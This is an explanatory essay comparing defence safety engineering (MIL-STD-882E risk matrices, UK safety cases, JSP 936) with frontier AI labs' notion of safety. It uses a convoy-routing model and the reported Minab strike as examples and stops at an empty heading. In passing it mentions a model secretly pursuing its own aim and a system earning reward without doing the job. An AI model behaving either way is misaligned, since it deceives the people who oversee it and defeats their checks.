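# What "AI safety" means in defence procurement and in frontier AI laboratories

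## The words and the institutions that use them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Armed forces and AI companies both say they want systems that are safe, reliable and assured, but they use those words differently. Defence engineers began to treat safety as a discipline of its own after the Second World War, in response to aircraft crashes and, later, missile explosions. They call a system safe when its risk of accidents in a particular use is acceptably low. Frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known), mostly mean that a model will not help someone do something like build a biological weapon, and will not itself act against the people in charge of it. The difference mattered less when the two groups had separate customers, but the laboratories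 now want defence work. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) lists decision support, intelligence and target acquisition among the uses they are pursuing.

### Who sets the rules

A program manager runs each US military purchase. Under a reorganisation that Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025, program managers answer to portfolio acquisition executives, senior officials who each control a group of related programs. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Hegseth calling each executive the "single accountable official" for the portfolio's results. The Air Force (2026) announced in July that it had retitled its acquisition executives to match.

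These executives also gain considerable control over the people who check the work. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (the Pentagon has used that name since September 2025) gives them direct supervision of testers and systems engineers, and aligns certification staff with them. It also calls for technical experts to help reduce the testing required for certification. The stated aim is still to deliver safe systems, but the strategy describes the department as a "risk-based decision-making organization" and treats checklist compliance as a fault to correct.

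A Pentagon instruction also requires a joint safety review for weapons and lasers, according to the Department of Defense. The department's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) names each service's review board: the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board and the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board. Software that only gives advice is neither a weapon nor a laser, so these boards may well never review it.

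In civil aviation, an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides whether American airliners are safe enough to certify. Manufacturers identify hazards, trace each one to components and give every component a reliability target, so that the aircraft as a whole meets the FAA's failure rate. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), a comparison of industries by Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes the method's success partly to the slow pace of change in airliner design. It also repeats a story about the method's limits. After a DC-10 crashed near Paris because a baggage door had failed, an interviewer asked the FAA's administrator how he could still consider the door safe, and he replied that of course it was safe because the FAA had certified it.

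Frontier laboratories write most of their own rules. In the Stanford lecture *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos (2026) describes a sequence that every major laboratory follows in some form. The company sets out principles in a governing document, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, and trains the model to follow them. Testers then attack the model to find harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and measure whether it has dangerous abilities. After release, filters screen the model's inputs and outputs, and staff watch for abuse. According to Stamos, in early 2026 the United States had no federal AI legislation, while the European Union required adversarial testing and incident reporting for the largest general-purpose models.

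### A convoy, and five words

A military could use a language model to recommend routes for supply convoys. A planner types in the cargo, destination and deadline, and the model uses maps, road reports and recent notices about mines to produce a route and the reasons for it. An officer approves the route and the drivers follow it. A wrong route could lead vehicles into a minefield.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* defines *safety* as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss, whether of life, equipment or a mission. No real system is completely free of accidents, so practitioners settle for less. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, as quoted in *System Safety* by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, aims at "acceptable risk" within limits of time, cost and effectiveness. Engineers reach that level by addressing hazards, which are conditions that could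 lead to an accident. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines the risk as how likely the hazard is to become real and how severe the harm would be. For the convoy, the hazard is that a recommended route crosses mined ground and nobody notices. The risk depends on how often that happens and how many vehicles are on the road when it does.

*Reliability* is the probability that something does what its specification requires, for a stated time and under stated conditions. People often confuse it with safety. A chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. If a nuclear plant protected itself by shutting down at every odd sensor reading, it would be safe but a very unreliable source of electricity.

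Both cases apply to the convoy. Suppose the specification asks for the fastest road that loaded trucks can use, according to last week's survey map. The model could meet it every time and still send a convoy over mines laid yesterday. If the model instead returns no route whenever its reports conflict, that is safe only if the convoy can wait safely, which it cannot do on an exposed road. Leveson draws the same contrast between industries, noting that a reactor can rely on shutdown for safety but an aircraft in flight often cannot.

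Software makes the confusion worse because it can do exactly what its designers asked and still cause a loss. *Engineering a Safer World* describes how the Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both worked as designed. When the legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, which the engineers expected. The software interpreted these signals as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines too early. For this reason, system safety engineers study whole systems, including the people and surroundings. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013), written for NASA, calls statements about the "safety of the valve" meaningless unless one knows where the valve will be used. Much the same is true of statements about the safety of a language model considered without its maps, its planner and its approving officer.

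*Security* is protection against deliberate attack. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference from safety with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect random errors. But an enemy who alters the message can also compute a new checksum, so detecting deliberate changes takes a code that depends on a secret key. In the convoy system, an out-of-date map is a safety problem and a false mine report planted by the enemy is a security problem, although both can lead a truck onto a mine.

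Sources draw the line between safety and security differently. Lin and colleagues draw it by intent, treating accidents as safety and attacks as security. Khlaaf draws it by the direction of harm, so that safety covers harm the system does to its surroundings and security covers harm done to the system by its surroundings. If a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, this is a security failure under the first definition. Under Khlaaf's, it is at least partly a safety matter, because the trick is an attack on the system but the resulting harm is to people outside it. Laboratories put much of their safety effort into such cases, so a scheme like that of Lin and colleagues would class a good part of what laboratories call safety as security.

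*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some person intends, and takes that person to be the developer. An aligned model can still fail for lack of ability, and alignment with a developer who wants to do damage makes a model more dangerous. Khlaaf argues that the older engineering vocabulary already has a word for alignment, *requirement*. Her example is a driverless car. The car must get into the correct lane before a turn, which is a requirement because it expresses what people want from the car. When it crosses a lane boundary, it must also not force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit. This is a safety requirement, because it comes from asking what harm the car might do while carrying out the first. Similarly, a model that tries its best to find the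 quickest route for a convoy is aligned with a planner in a hurry, but someone still has to ask whether the route is mined.

Her argument is strongest against people who treat alignment as the whole of safety, and weaker against *Foundational Challenges*, which claims only that alignment contributes to safety. A model that secretly pursued its own aim would be a hazard in any convoy system, and an engineer should list it as one.

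*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property, and also the work of producing that evidence. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* counts behavioural tests, explanations of a model's inner workings and a developer's responsible practices as forms of assurance. The term is meaningful only when the property is named. Even excellent evidence that the convoy model refuses to help with nerve agents is not evidence about its routes.

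### Two histories

System safety grew out of aircraft crashes. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them. The Air Force blamed most of the accidents on pilots, but many flight engineers in industry argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft as they did stability or strength. The phrase "system safety" may date from a 1954 seminar paper by one of these engineers, C.O. Miller.

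Missiles came next, and their accidents could not be blamed on pilots. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within eighteen months of becoming operational. According to an Air Force account of one such loss, which Leveson reproduces, the designers had sized the counterweights of the silo's elevator for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. They had not considered that a test crew would have to lower the missile with its fuel still on board. On the first attempt, the drive held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell. Repairing the faults that investigators found across the fleet would have cost so much that the United States retired the system and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service.

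Until then the working method had been "fly-fix-fly", which meant investigating each crash, correcting its cause and carrying on. Nobody could accept even one crash involving nuclear weapons. The Air Force issued a system safety specification in 1962, and Minuteman became the first weapon with a formal safety program written into its contract. The Pentagon extended the requirement to all its development contracts in 1966 and published the standard MIL-STD-882 in June 1969. NASA adopted the same methods after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Defense Secretary William Perry abolished military standards in 1994 in favour of commercial ones, but the Pentagon later restored MIL-STD-882 in what Leveson considers a watered-down form. The version now in force is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

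AI safety started from accidents that had not happened. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether a machine with general intelligence might threaten humanity's survival. In 2016 the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned that worry into a list of engineering tasks:

- avoiding damage done on the way to a goal
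- stopping a system from earning its reward without doing the job
- supervising work that people cannot fully check
- letting a system learn by trial without dangerous trials
- coping with conditions unlike those in training

The paper was about accidents and treated security as a separate but related field. A missile engineer of the 1960s would have recognised much of the paper.

The field then widened as companies released chat models to the public and researchers turned to what users might do with them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that between 2020 and 2025, work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. The shares for years with fewer than 50 papers are unstable, but a change that large is unlikely to be noise. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, as Lin and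 colleagues note, includes malicious use in its definition of safety. Safety also came to include content and bias. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, counts both among the risks in scope. Work on bias had developed mostly in a separate field, AI ethics, which *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces to older research on the social effects of algorithms.

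Some scholars think this story makes the two lineages look further apart than they are. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which also concern reliability engineers. It concludes that AI safety research extends older engineering practice. But its search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which was bound to bring in such papers, and it covered mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023. Much of what laboratories write about safety never goes through peer review, so the finding is better evidence about universities than about Anthropic or OpenAI.

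### One word or several

When a Pentagon official and a laboratory both ask for safe AI, do they disagree about what "safe" means, which dangers deserve attention, or who has the right to use the word?

Khlaaf takes the first view, arguing that some AI researchers' definitions may directly contradict the engineering one because they equate safety with a system doing what its makers intend. The second view also has decent evidence. *Foundational Challenges* takes its definition of safety from Leveson, so at least some language-model researchers start from the engineers' meaning. The difference is in coverage. In a chart by Stamos, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover misuse and loss of control but not operational accidents, the category in which he puts a driverless car that hits a pedestrian. A truck on a mine also belongs in that category.

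The third view, roughly the FAA administrator's, is that a thing is safe when the right office has found it so. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the boundaries of the field influence whom the public treats as an expert and who is heard when governments make policy. They would define AI safety as all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. That definition would plainly cover the convoy, but an acquisition executive could not use it to decide whose approval to trust.

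Suppose that executive, a certifier and the head of a laboratory's safety team read the same test results for the convoy model and disagree about whether it is safe. If they have different dangers in mind, they can test for all of them. If they are using different definitions of "safe", more tests will not help until they say which property they are testing for. They might also agree on the dangers and the definition but disagree about who gets to approve the model for use.

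## The US military view: safety is accepted accident risk in a fielded system

The Pentagon issued MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard for US military programs, in May 2012 and amended it in September 2023. The standard defines safety as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness" or damage to equipment, property or the environment. In practice, engineers settle for acceptable risk, which is risk that the appropriate official is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". The standard calls accidents mishaps and defines a mishap as an "event or series of events resulting in unintentional death", injury, illness or damage.

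The case for formally accepting risk is that armed forces cannot avoid danger. A supply unit that refuses every road that might be mined will leave other soldiers without ammunition. Somebody always decides how much risk the drivers run, and it is better if that person is named, has a written list of the hazards and has enough rank to say no. This can still sound like the FAA administrator's answer about the DC-10 door, that the risk is acceptable because somebody accepted it, but the acceptance covers a particular configuration of a particular system, so nobody can accept the risk of "the model" in general.

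The Pentagon kept its own standard partly to protect this arrangement. US law requires agencies to use commercial standards where practical, and *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a working group's search for a replacement. The group found 31 candidates, judged only one worth a full evaluation, and then rejected it. Among other faults, that candidate had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone's approval before a system exposed people to its hazards.

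The group then turned to revising the standard. By October 2024 it had listed 62 gaps, and the Air Force was to publish a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in stages if the Pentagon's standards council approved (DeLuca and Vega, *MIL-STD-882E*, 2024). The successor does not seem to have appeared. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists the 2023 amendment, Change 1, as current, and an Air Force test centre, the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, still cites it in local rules dated 1 May 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program*, 2026).

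### Eight steps and a signature

The standard sets out a process with eight elements, which normally run in this order:

1. The program manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, and set up a tracking log that both can read.
2. They look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the people who use it and the setting. For the convoy, one entry might be that a mine report arrives after the model has drawn its route.
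3. They rate how severe the resulting mishap could be and how probable it is.
4. They list ways to reduce the risk and estimate how much each would help.
5. They choose among these measures and put them in place.
6. They check, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, that the measures are there and that they work.
7. An official with the right authority accepts the remaining risk, before the system exposes anyone to it.
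8. After fielding, the program office keeps the log up to date. If a new hazard turns up, or an old one proves worse than expected, an official has to accept the risk again.

The standard also ranks the ways of reducing risk. The best is to choose a design that eliminates the hazard, such as sending the supplies by air. Next are design changes that make the mishap rarer or milder, such as limiting the model to roads that engineers have recently cleared. Engineered devices come third, such as separate software that blocks any route through a reported minefield, and warnings come fourth. Procedures and training come last, and programs should avoid relying on them alone where a mishap could kill. An officer's approval of the route is a procedure, so human sign-off, probably the safeguard outsiders mention most often when they discuss military AI, is in the lowest-ranked category.

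### Rating the risk

A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. It is Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss a day or more of work, do moderate and reversible environmental damage, or cost at least $100,000. Less severe mishaps are Negligible.

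Engineers combine severity with probability to get a risk level:

| Probability of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
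| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

A hazard that could kill never rates Low, however improbable it is. Designers can move it to the bottom row of the risk matrix only by removing the hazard. Training and protective equipment do not count as removal.

The numbers in the left-hand column are optional examples, and a program may use others if it records them. The program also has to choose whether to measure probability per trip, per year or by some other unit, and this choice can change the risk level. Suppose a truck's brakes fail once in 2,000 trips, and the failure could kill the driver. The probability per trip is 0.0005, which is Remote, so the risk is Serious. If the fleet makes 1,000 trips a year, the expected number of failures is 0.5 a year, which is Frequent, so the risk is High.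 Under the Arnold centre's rules, a hazard probability is "without meaning" unless someone states the period of exposure.

The level of a risk determines who can accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the program manager accepts Medium and Low risks, an official at program executive officer level accepts Serious risks, and the service or agency's acquisition executive accepts High risks. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. The standard requires this representative to be equal in rank to the accepting official.

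The users' representative matters because the officials who accept risk also answer for cost and schedule. The November 2025 reorganisation adds to the pressure on these officials by giving portfolio executives direct supervision of the testers as well. Local rules can also change who accepts a risk. At the Arnold centre, the commander can accept a High risk in the centre's own facilities without consulting anyone outside, and higher-level safety offices are told within five working days.

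### Grading software by what it controls

Engineers can measure how fast brakes wear out across many trucks, but software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start and appear whenever certain inputs trigger them. Programmers also tend to write each program for one application, so there is little historical data. The standard describes estimating the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best", so for software it replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has.

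Testers can estimate a language model's error rate by giving it ten thousand routing problems and counting the mistakes. That is worth doing, but the estimate holds only for problems like those in the sample, and an enemy laying mines is trying to create new ones. Ten thousand problems are also too few to show that the error rate belongs in the Improbable row. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*, so showing this would take around three million flawless trials, each with a known right answer.

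The standard has five control categories. Each one, combined with the severity of the possible mishap, gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
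| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, meaning how much analysis and testing the program must do. A lower index means that the software needs more evidence, not that it is bad. At 5, the program doesn't have to do any further safety work. At 4, it must run tests aimed specifically at safety. At 3, it must test in more depth and analyse the software's requirements and architecture. At 2, it must also analyse the detailed design, and at 1, the code as well.

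For the convoy, the severity is Catastrophic throughout, because a route into a minefield could kill. If the model only gives advice, and the approving officer has a separately maintained map of mined areas, the nearest category is 4 and the index is 3. If the same model drives the trucks at a speed that leaves nobody time to intervene, the category is 1 and the index is 1. Although the model has not changed, the program now has to analyse its design and code.

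The advisory case is harder to classify than the table suggests. Category 4 is for "safety-related" information, a term the standard elsewhere reserves for Marginal and Negligible mishaps. A strict reviewer could insist on category 3, which raises the index to 2. But category 3 also requires several independent safeguards, and this case has only one officer with one map.

A program that skips the required work must record the gap as a risk. If the index is 3, the risk is Medium and the program manager can accept it alone. If the index is 1, the risk is High and the manager must either pay for the analysis or ask the service's acquisition executive to accept the risk. This gives managers a reason to keep describing a model as advisory for as long as they can.

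### When there is no code to read

It is unclear what analysing a language model's code would involve. The standard's definition of software includes "computer data" as well as instructions, so it covers a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training. But engineers cannot review weights as they review code. In a conventional route planner, they can find and check the lines that exclude mined roads. Following the standard's guidance depends on finding such code, since analysts trace each safety-significant function to the module that carries it out, but nobody can identify the module in a language model that avoids mines.

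The model comes with a fairly short ordinary program that runs the input through the weights. A contractor could review every line of that program and report the task complete without learning how the model behaves, because the same program would run a model trained to send trucks into minefields.

One response is to assume that the software will fail. According to slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), an industry group, engineers typically set the probability of software failure to 1 in fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause a mishap, unless analysis supports a lower figure. In the truck example, they would assume that the model will pick a mined road and work out what would stop the truck.

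An appendix to the standard gives a way to rate the risk from a software defect by counting the working, independent barriers that remain before a mishap that could kill. With no barriers left the risk is High, with one it is Serious, with two Medium and with three Low. The convoy might have a program that blocks routes through reported minefields, an officer with a map, and a mine-clearing vehicle at the head of the column. These count as three barriers only if they are independent. If the program and the officer's map draw on the same database, one missing report would make both fail.

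The officer may also be a weaker barrier than the appendix implies. The Arnold centre's rules put the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. Analysts there who rely on a person as a main safeguard may not rate a mishap as less likely than level C (Occasional in the standard). The standard's matrix classes an Occasional mishap that could kill as a High risk.

Another response is to use a kind of analysis that requires no access to the weights. For software hazards, the same rules suggest Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that Leveson developed. Analysts list the commands in a system, work out when each would be dangerous, and look for missing or wrong information that could lead someone to give it anyway. In the convoy, approving a route is dangerous when the mine reports are out of date, so the analysts would ask how the officer could tell.

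The Army's Aviation and Missile Command is adapting its risk assessment for the same purpose. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) sets out a roadmap to safety certification for AI-enabled systems, which includes collecting and curating the supporting data. On a Department of Defense page about system safety, the Pentagon's engineering office calls it "imperative" to develop the discipline further for AI and autonomy.

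None of these proposals defines for a program manager when the code analysis of a language model is finished, but the standard's fallback still works. If the program cannot do the analysis, it records a High risk, and a senior official has to decide whether to run the model. That record shows the gap in understanding, which a good test score could easily have hidden.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

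Autonomous weapons, unlike the convoy's trucks, are also subject to DoD Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

It does require that commanders and operators can exercise judgment over the use of force. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, summarise the engineering requirements. The weapons must undergo rigorous verification and validation, with testing both in development and in realistic operations. Designers must build in system safety and protection against tampering and cyberattack. The Pentagon's research and engineering chief sets standards for testing and safety certification, focused on preventing unintended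 engagements and interference by outsiders. With some exceptions, senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

An unintended engagement is, roughly, the use of force against people or things the commander did not mean to target. The directive therefore deals mainly with weapons that do something the commander did not intend. It is much less useful when the weapon does exactly what the commander intended but the commander is wrong about what is at the target.

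### Minab, and the word "unintentional"

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, and most public information about the causes comes from officials talking to reporters.

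Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and over-reliance on AI for a US strike on an Iranian primary school, according to US press reports relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Intelligence files had listed the school as a military site for years, although commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, expected Palantir's targeting platform, Maven, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

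Sources dispute how much the AI contributed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, claims more in its headline than in its text, which lists AI as one of several causes, including staffing cuts.

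The strike was plausibly a mishap under the standard's wording, because the planners did not intend to kill children if they believed that the site was military. The standard's definition of a system includes personnel and data, so an out-of-date target record can be a hazard. However, no report faults the missiles, and engineers apply the standard one program at a time. A missile, a targeting platform and an intelligence database are likely to have different owners. The standard says in an appendix that ownership of such a combined system "can become difficult to determine".

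The definition of a mishap covers only unintentional harm, except that it also includes environmental harm from planned events. A test firing that pollutes a stream exactly as expected is therefore a mishap. Intentional harm to people is excluded because weapons are meant to kill, and otherwise every weapon that worked would be unsafe. But this leaves the status of some deaths unclear, such as those of civilians whom a commander expected a strike to kill when ordering it. It also makes it easy to treat a strike that went to plan as outside the engineers' responsibility, even when the plan rested on a mistake.

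The 2023 amendment partly addressed harm to civilians. Hales says it added a definition of civilian harm that covers civilian deaths and injuries from military operations and does not mention intent. It also listed civilian-harm requirements among those a program may have to include in its specifications. Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap. The plan behind the amendment gave examples of desired features for future weapons, including ways to make a munition safe, abort after launch and adjust explosive yield. At Minab, an abort would have helped only if someone had noticed the error while the missiles were in the air.

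The label matters because, after the most serious kinds of mishap, the program's engineers must give investigators their analysis of the hazards and recommend changes to the equipment. A separate Department of Defense instruction, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), covers civilian harm. The Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* points out that this instruction also directs the Pentagon's acquisition and engineering chiefs to account for civilian harm in system safety policy. If officials treat a strike like Minab purely as a targeting matter, nobody may ask the engineers to recommend changes to the equipment.

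A mishap can also violate the law of war, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. If the attackers made an honest mistake, the deaths look more like a mishap and less like a deliberate attack on civilians. But the mistake does not excuse skipping an available check, and the 2019 record suggests that a check was available.

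Whether it was an AI failure depends on what Maven was supposed to do. If it was meant to suggest targets from the records it had, it may have worked as specified, like the Mars Polar Lander's software. But some staff apparently relied on it to catch bad records. Whatever control category the Pentagon gave Maven, software that people rely on to find errors has more influence than software that advises an officer with independent sources. It needs more supporting evidence, and someone should have to formally accept the added risk. The convoy model would gain influence in the same way, without any paperwork, if the approving officer stopped looking at the map.

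## British defence and the certification bodies: safety is an argument that must convince a regulator

A British supplier of the convoy planner would have to argue in writing that the planner is safe. Defence Standard 00-056, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), calls for a safety case whenever a contractor supplies a whole system. A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A supplier that already follows the American MIL-STD-882E can reuse much of its evidence, but must add the argument and rework the American risk matrix around risk to life.

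Britain's offshore oil industry also formally adopted safety cases, after Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, as *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recounts. Work on the first draft of 00-056 began in 1989. According to Geary, in *Safety Management*, the drafters started from a large defence contractor's existing procedures.

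The British define *safe* as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", where harm means harm to people. If an empty vehicle worth $10 million burns out, that is a Catastrophic mishap under the American definitions, but it is an accident under the British ones only if somebody is hurt. The British definition of a hazard does, however, include damage to equipment.

### As low as reasonably practicable

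As an employer, the UK Ministry of Defence must protect its staff "so far as is reasonably practicable" under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Engineers usually express this as a duty to reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024), a chapter of the ministry's safety rulebook, explains that whoever controls the activity must show that the cost of any further precaution would be "grossly disproportionate" to the risk it removes.

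Suppose a second, independent source of mine reports would cost £1 million over the life of the convoy planner and prevent an expected 0.2 deaths. If analysts value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000, and the purchase would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But under ALARP the ministry must buy the reports unless it can show that paying two and a half times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, which would be hard to argue when drivers' lives are at stake.

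A risk can be ALARP and still be too high to accept, so it must also be tolerable. JSP 815 has a top band for risks that only exceptional circumstances can justify, such as combat or saving a life, and it allows the boundaries between bands to move with the situation. The risk from the same planner might be intolerable on an exercise in Wales but tolerable when a surrounded unit is running out of ammunition.

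As in the American system, a contractor cannot accept a risk to life on the military's behalf. The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle adds a legal test of whether the official who accepts the risk should have done more to reduce it first.

### What goes into a safety case

For the convoy planner, the main claim might be that its routes do not expose drivers to intolerable risk on surveyed roads, provided that the mine reports are less than six hours old and an officer checks every route. The supplier would break this into smaller claims, for example that the planner never relies on an expired report, and support each one with test results, analysis or field records.

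The supplier must also state its assumptions, list the limits on use, and explain how ignoring each limit would affect safety. A commander under fire may have to ignore one. The standard provides for a separate command summary, which gives the person in charge the essentials of the safety argument.

The supplier also has to look for evidence against its own safety case. In a trial of the convoy planner, this could mean going through every route that an officer rejected and finding out why. The requirement is sensible because the people who write safety cases usually want them to succeed.

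Under JSP 815, the project's senior responsible owner or the user owns the safety case, and regulators in the Defence Safety Authority check it. The regulators are part of the ministry, so they are less separate from the buyer than the FAA is from an aircraft manufacturer. They are still separate from the project team, which is under pressure to deliver.

Some products don't need a safety case of their own. The standard's guidance gives the example of a commercial winch. Its maker can supply a short summary of its load limits, the ways it can fail and the danger of trapped hands. If the navy uses the winch to lower a lifeboat, the safety case covers the whole lifeboat system, and the engineers may decide to fit a guard around the winch. A general-purpose language model is a bit like the winch, because its maker doesn't know what system the customer will build it into. But the maker of a winch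 can measure its load limit, and nobody knows how to produce an equally dependable figure for a language model.

### JSP 936 and "dependable" AI

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its main rules for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Under these rules, an AI system is dependable to the extent that users can rely on its "safe, secure and correct operation" in a given context. The rules explicitly cover logistics planning, so they would apply to the convoy. They do not cover common office tools whose output poses little risk.

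JSP 936 has five ethical principles:

- **Human-centricity.** Teams must identify everyone the system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess the good and bad effects on them.
- **Responsibility.** Named people must answer for what the system does, and there must be clearly defined means of human control.
- **Understanding.** The people who build, use and oversee the system must understand it well enough for their role.
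- **Bias and harm mitigation.** Those responsible must look for unintended bias and harm, and keep looking as the system learns or moves to a new use.
- **Reliability.** The system must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

The last principle is much wider than reliability in the engineering sense, because it includes handling inputs the system was not designed for and resisting attack. A British official who calls a model unreliable may therefore mean that an enemy could deceive it, even if it makes almost no mistakes in ordinary use.

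The ministry substantially qualifies its principle of understanding. It accepts that it can be impossible to explain in human terms how a machine learning system reached a particular decision, and relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. It also accepts that engineers often cannot trace a requirement into a learned model as they would into ordinary code. In that case, the team must show that the training method and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. This gives British engineers a method where the American standard calls for analysis of code that doesn't exist, but the method depends on knowing what data went into the model.

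Quality, safety and security are treated separately. Quality covers controlled processes, such as tracking which version of the data produced which version of the model. For safety, existing standards apply, including 00-056 and its companion for software, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). For security, teams must consider poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause model errors, and must also include these risks in the relevant safety cases.

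In a separate section on assurance, the ministry recognises "assurance risk", the danger that the checking process is inadequate because the requirements are vague or the model is too complex. Teams must not use AI where this risk is too great. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, defines *assurance* broadly in its work for British national security. The term covers whether a system does what the supplier promised and nothing it shouldn't, whether it fits the values of the organisation using it, and whether it is lawful and suitable for the setting. An "assured" model could meet one of these criteria and fail another, so a buyer should ask which ones the supplier checked.

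JSP 936 also uses route planning as an example. If AI takes over a job people used to do, the team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. This is a reasonable minimum, but it can hide a change in who bears the risk. Suppose officers and the model each send one convoy in 2,000 into danger, but the officers' errors are scattered while the model's all occur in one heavily mined district. The average risk is the same, but drivers in that district are much worse off. Matching the old risk also does not satisfy ALARP if a cheap precaution could reduce the new risk further.

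### What suppliers have to provide

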